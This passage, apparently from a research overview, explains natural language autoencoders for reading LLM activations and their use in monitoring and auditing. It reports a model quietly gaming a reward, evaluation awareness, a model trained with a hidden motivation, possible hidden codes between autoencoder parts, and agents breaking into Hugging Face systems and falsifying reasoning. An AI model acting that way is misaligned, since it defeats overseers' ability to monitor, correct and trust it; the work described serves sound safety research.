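The best-developed example of this kind of testing involves a newer type of reading, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic trained language models to describe activations in English. With a probe, people have to choose a concept in advance, and with an SAE, they have to work out afterwards what each dictionary entry means. An NLA requires neither step. Its English description takes the place of the code, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes.

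An NLA has two parts, both starting as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation h in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description z, several hundred tokens long. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

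An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received an activation as input, so the researchers first fine-tuned both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. The reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this stage and 60% to 80% after full training. A KL penalty kept the descriptions fluent.

The training objective doesn't require descriptions to be true. A verbaliser could get a good reconstruction by repeating the input text, or by using a code that only the reconstructor can decode. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not find either to be a significant problem in current NLAs, but they can't rule it out for later ones. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that developers validate released NLAs with the same reconstruction score they train them on.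 Evidence that the descriptions are accurate has to come from other tests.

### How Anthropic checked the descriptions

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the end of that line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "habit" to "house" in the description, then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two activations to the model's activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the intervention worked only about half the time.

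That edit might have just made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The model had to name a random odd number, but its instructions revealed that the scoring function rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edited words had nothing to do with odd numbers, so this is stronger evidence that the description captured something the model used.

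NLAs also helped the researchers find out why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Their descriptions mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to suspect, and then find, training examples that paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated response.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had no true labels for evaluation awareness, a model's suspicion that it is being tested, so they compared situations that should produce different amounts of it. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports signs of awareness in 16% of cases in a test of destructive actions during coding, on 26% of problems in a programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. Rewriting the tests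 to be more realistic also reduced the readings.

These differences go in the predicted direction, but the verbaliser is itself a capable language model and might infer from the content of an artificial-looking scenario that the scenario is a test, even if the model under study did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list this ability to add inferences among the method's limitations. Asking an ordinary language model whether the original text looks like a test would provide a baseline, as a text-only classifier does for a probe.

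The researchers also gave NLAs to an automated auditor investigating a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that they had trained to have a hidden motivation. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% when it had other tools.

### False claims in the descriptions

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. In the rhyming test, one included a quotation about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. The researchers found that the general theme is usually right even when the specifics are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They recommend reading for themes and confirming any finding with another method. An invented account of the model's reasoning is harder to catch than an invented quotation because a reader can't check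 it against the original text.

More training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested NLAs for Qwen3-8B over 500 training iterations. Every test score rose sharply in the first 100. After that, the descriptions became less useful for identifying the period of a book or the method behind a mathematical answer, though the reconstructions kept improving. Information that helps an auditor may contribute little to reconstruction, so further training can replace it with information that contributes more.

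Rewarding true claims about the text and penalising false ones during a short final stage of training made the descriptions more accurate. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

The hardest test was also the most relevant to diagnosis. Qwen3-8B answered 30 multiple-choice questions with a mark beside the correct option, then one with the mark beside a wrong option. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark and checked whether its answer changed, which gave them an independent label for the cause of the error. A judge who saw only the NLA's description then had to say whether the mark had misled the model. The judge's accuracy did not improve after the first 100 iterations or with any of the changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about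 what the model would have done under other conditions. If so, an NLA can suggest why a behaviour changed, but confirming the cause requires changing the prompt or the activations and running the model again.

As with SAEs, developers can sometimes reuse an NLA after further training. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that NLAs trained on an original model explained nearly as much of the variance in lightly fine-tuned versions as in the original. A developer should still check the descriptions on the new model, because the tests on Qwen3-8B show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful descriptions.

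### How far developers and governments rely on internal readings

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now gives more weight to near-term safety work. Developers have mostly monitored models by reading their outputs and written reasoning, and the team expects this to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning internally. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

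Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on methods for translating activations into text, though Lindsey writes that these methods are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Their use in production is still a change since May, when Anthropic described NLAs as too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and says researchers poorly understand their effects and limits. It also repeats a warning from *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), for which the institute interviewed outside experts, that some of the most useful techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

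Investigators sometimes have no internal readings. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR investigated using about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' written reasoning, and found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Henry notes that METR's 91-page report never mentions activations or interpretability, and that METR could not run the main model involved.

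Henry also cites Neel Nanda's view that interpretability can add value as one layer of defence, even if it misses many cases, provided that its errors don't coincide with those of the other layers. For example, if a monitor that reads text misses 10% of incidents and a probe misses 40%, together they would miss 4% if their errors were independent, but 10% if the probe also missed everything the text monitor missed. A developer can estimate the real figure by running both monitors on the same labelled incidents and counting those that neither flags.
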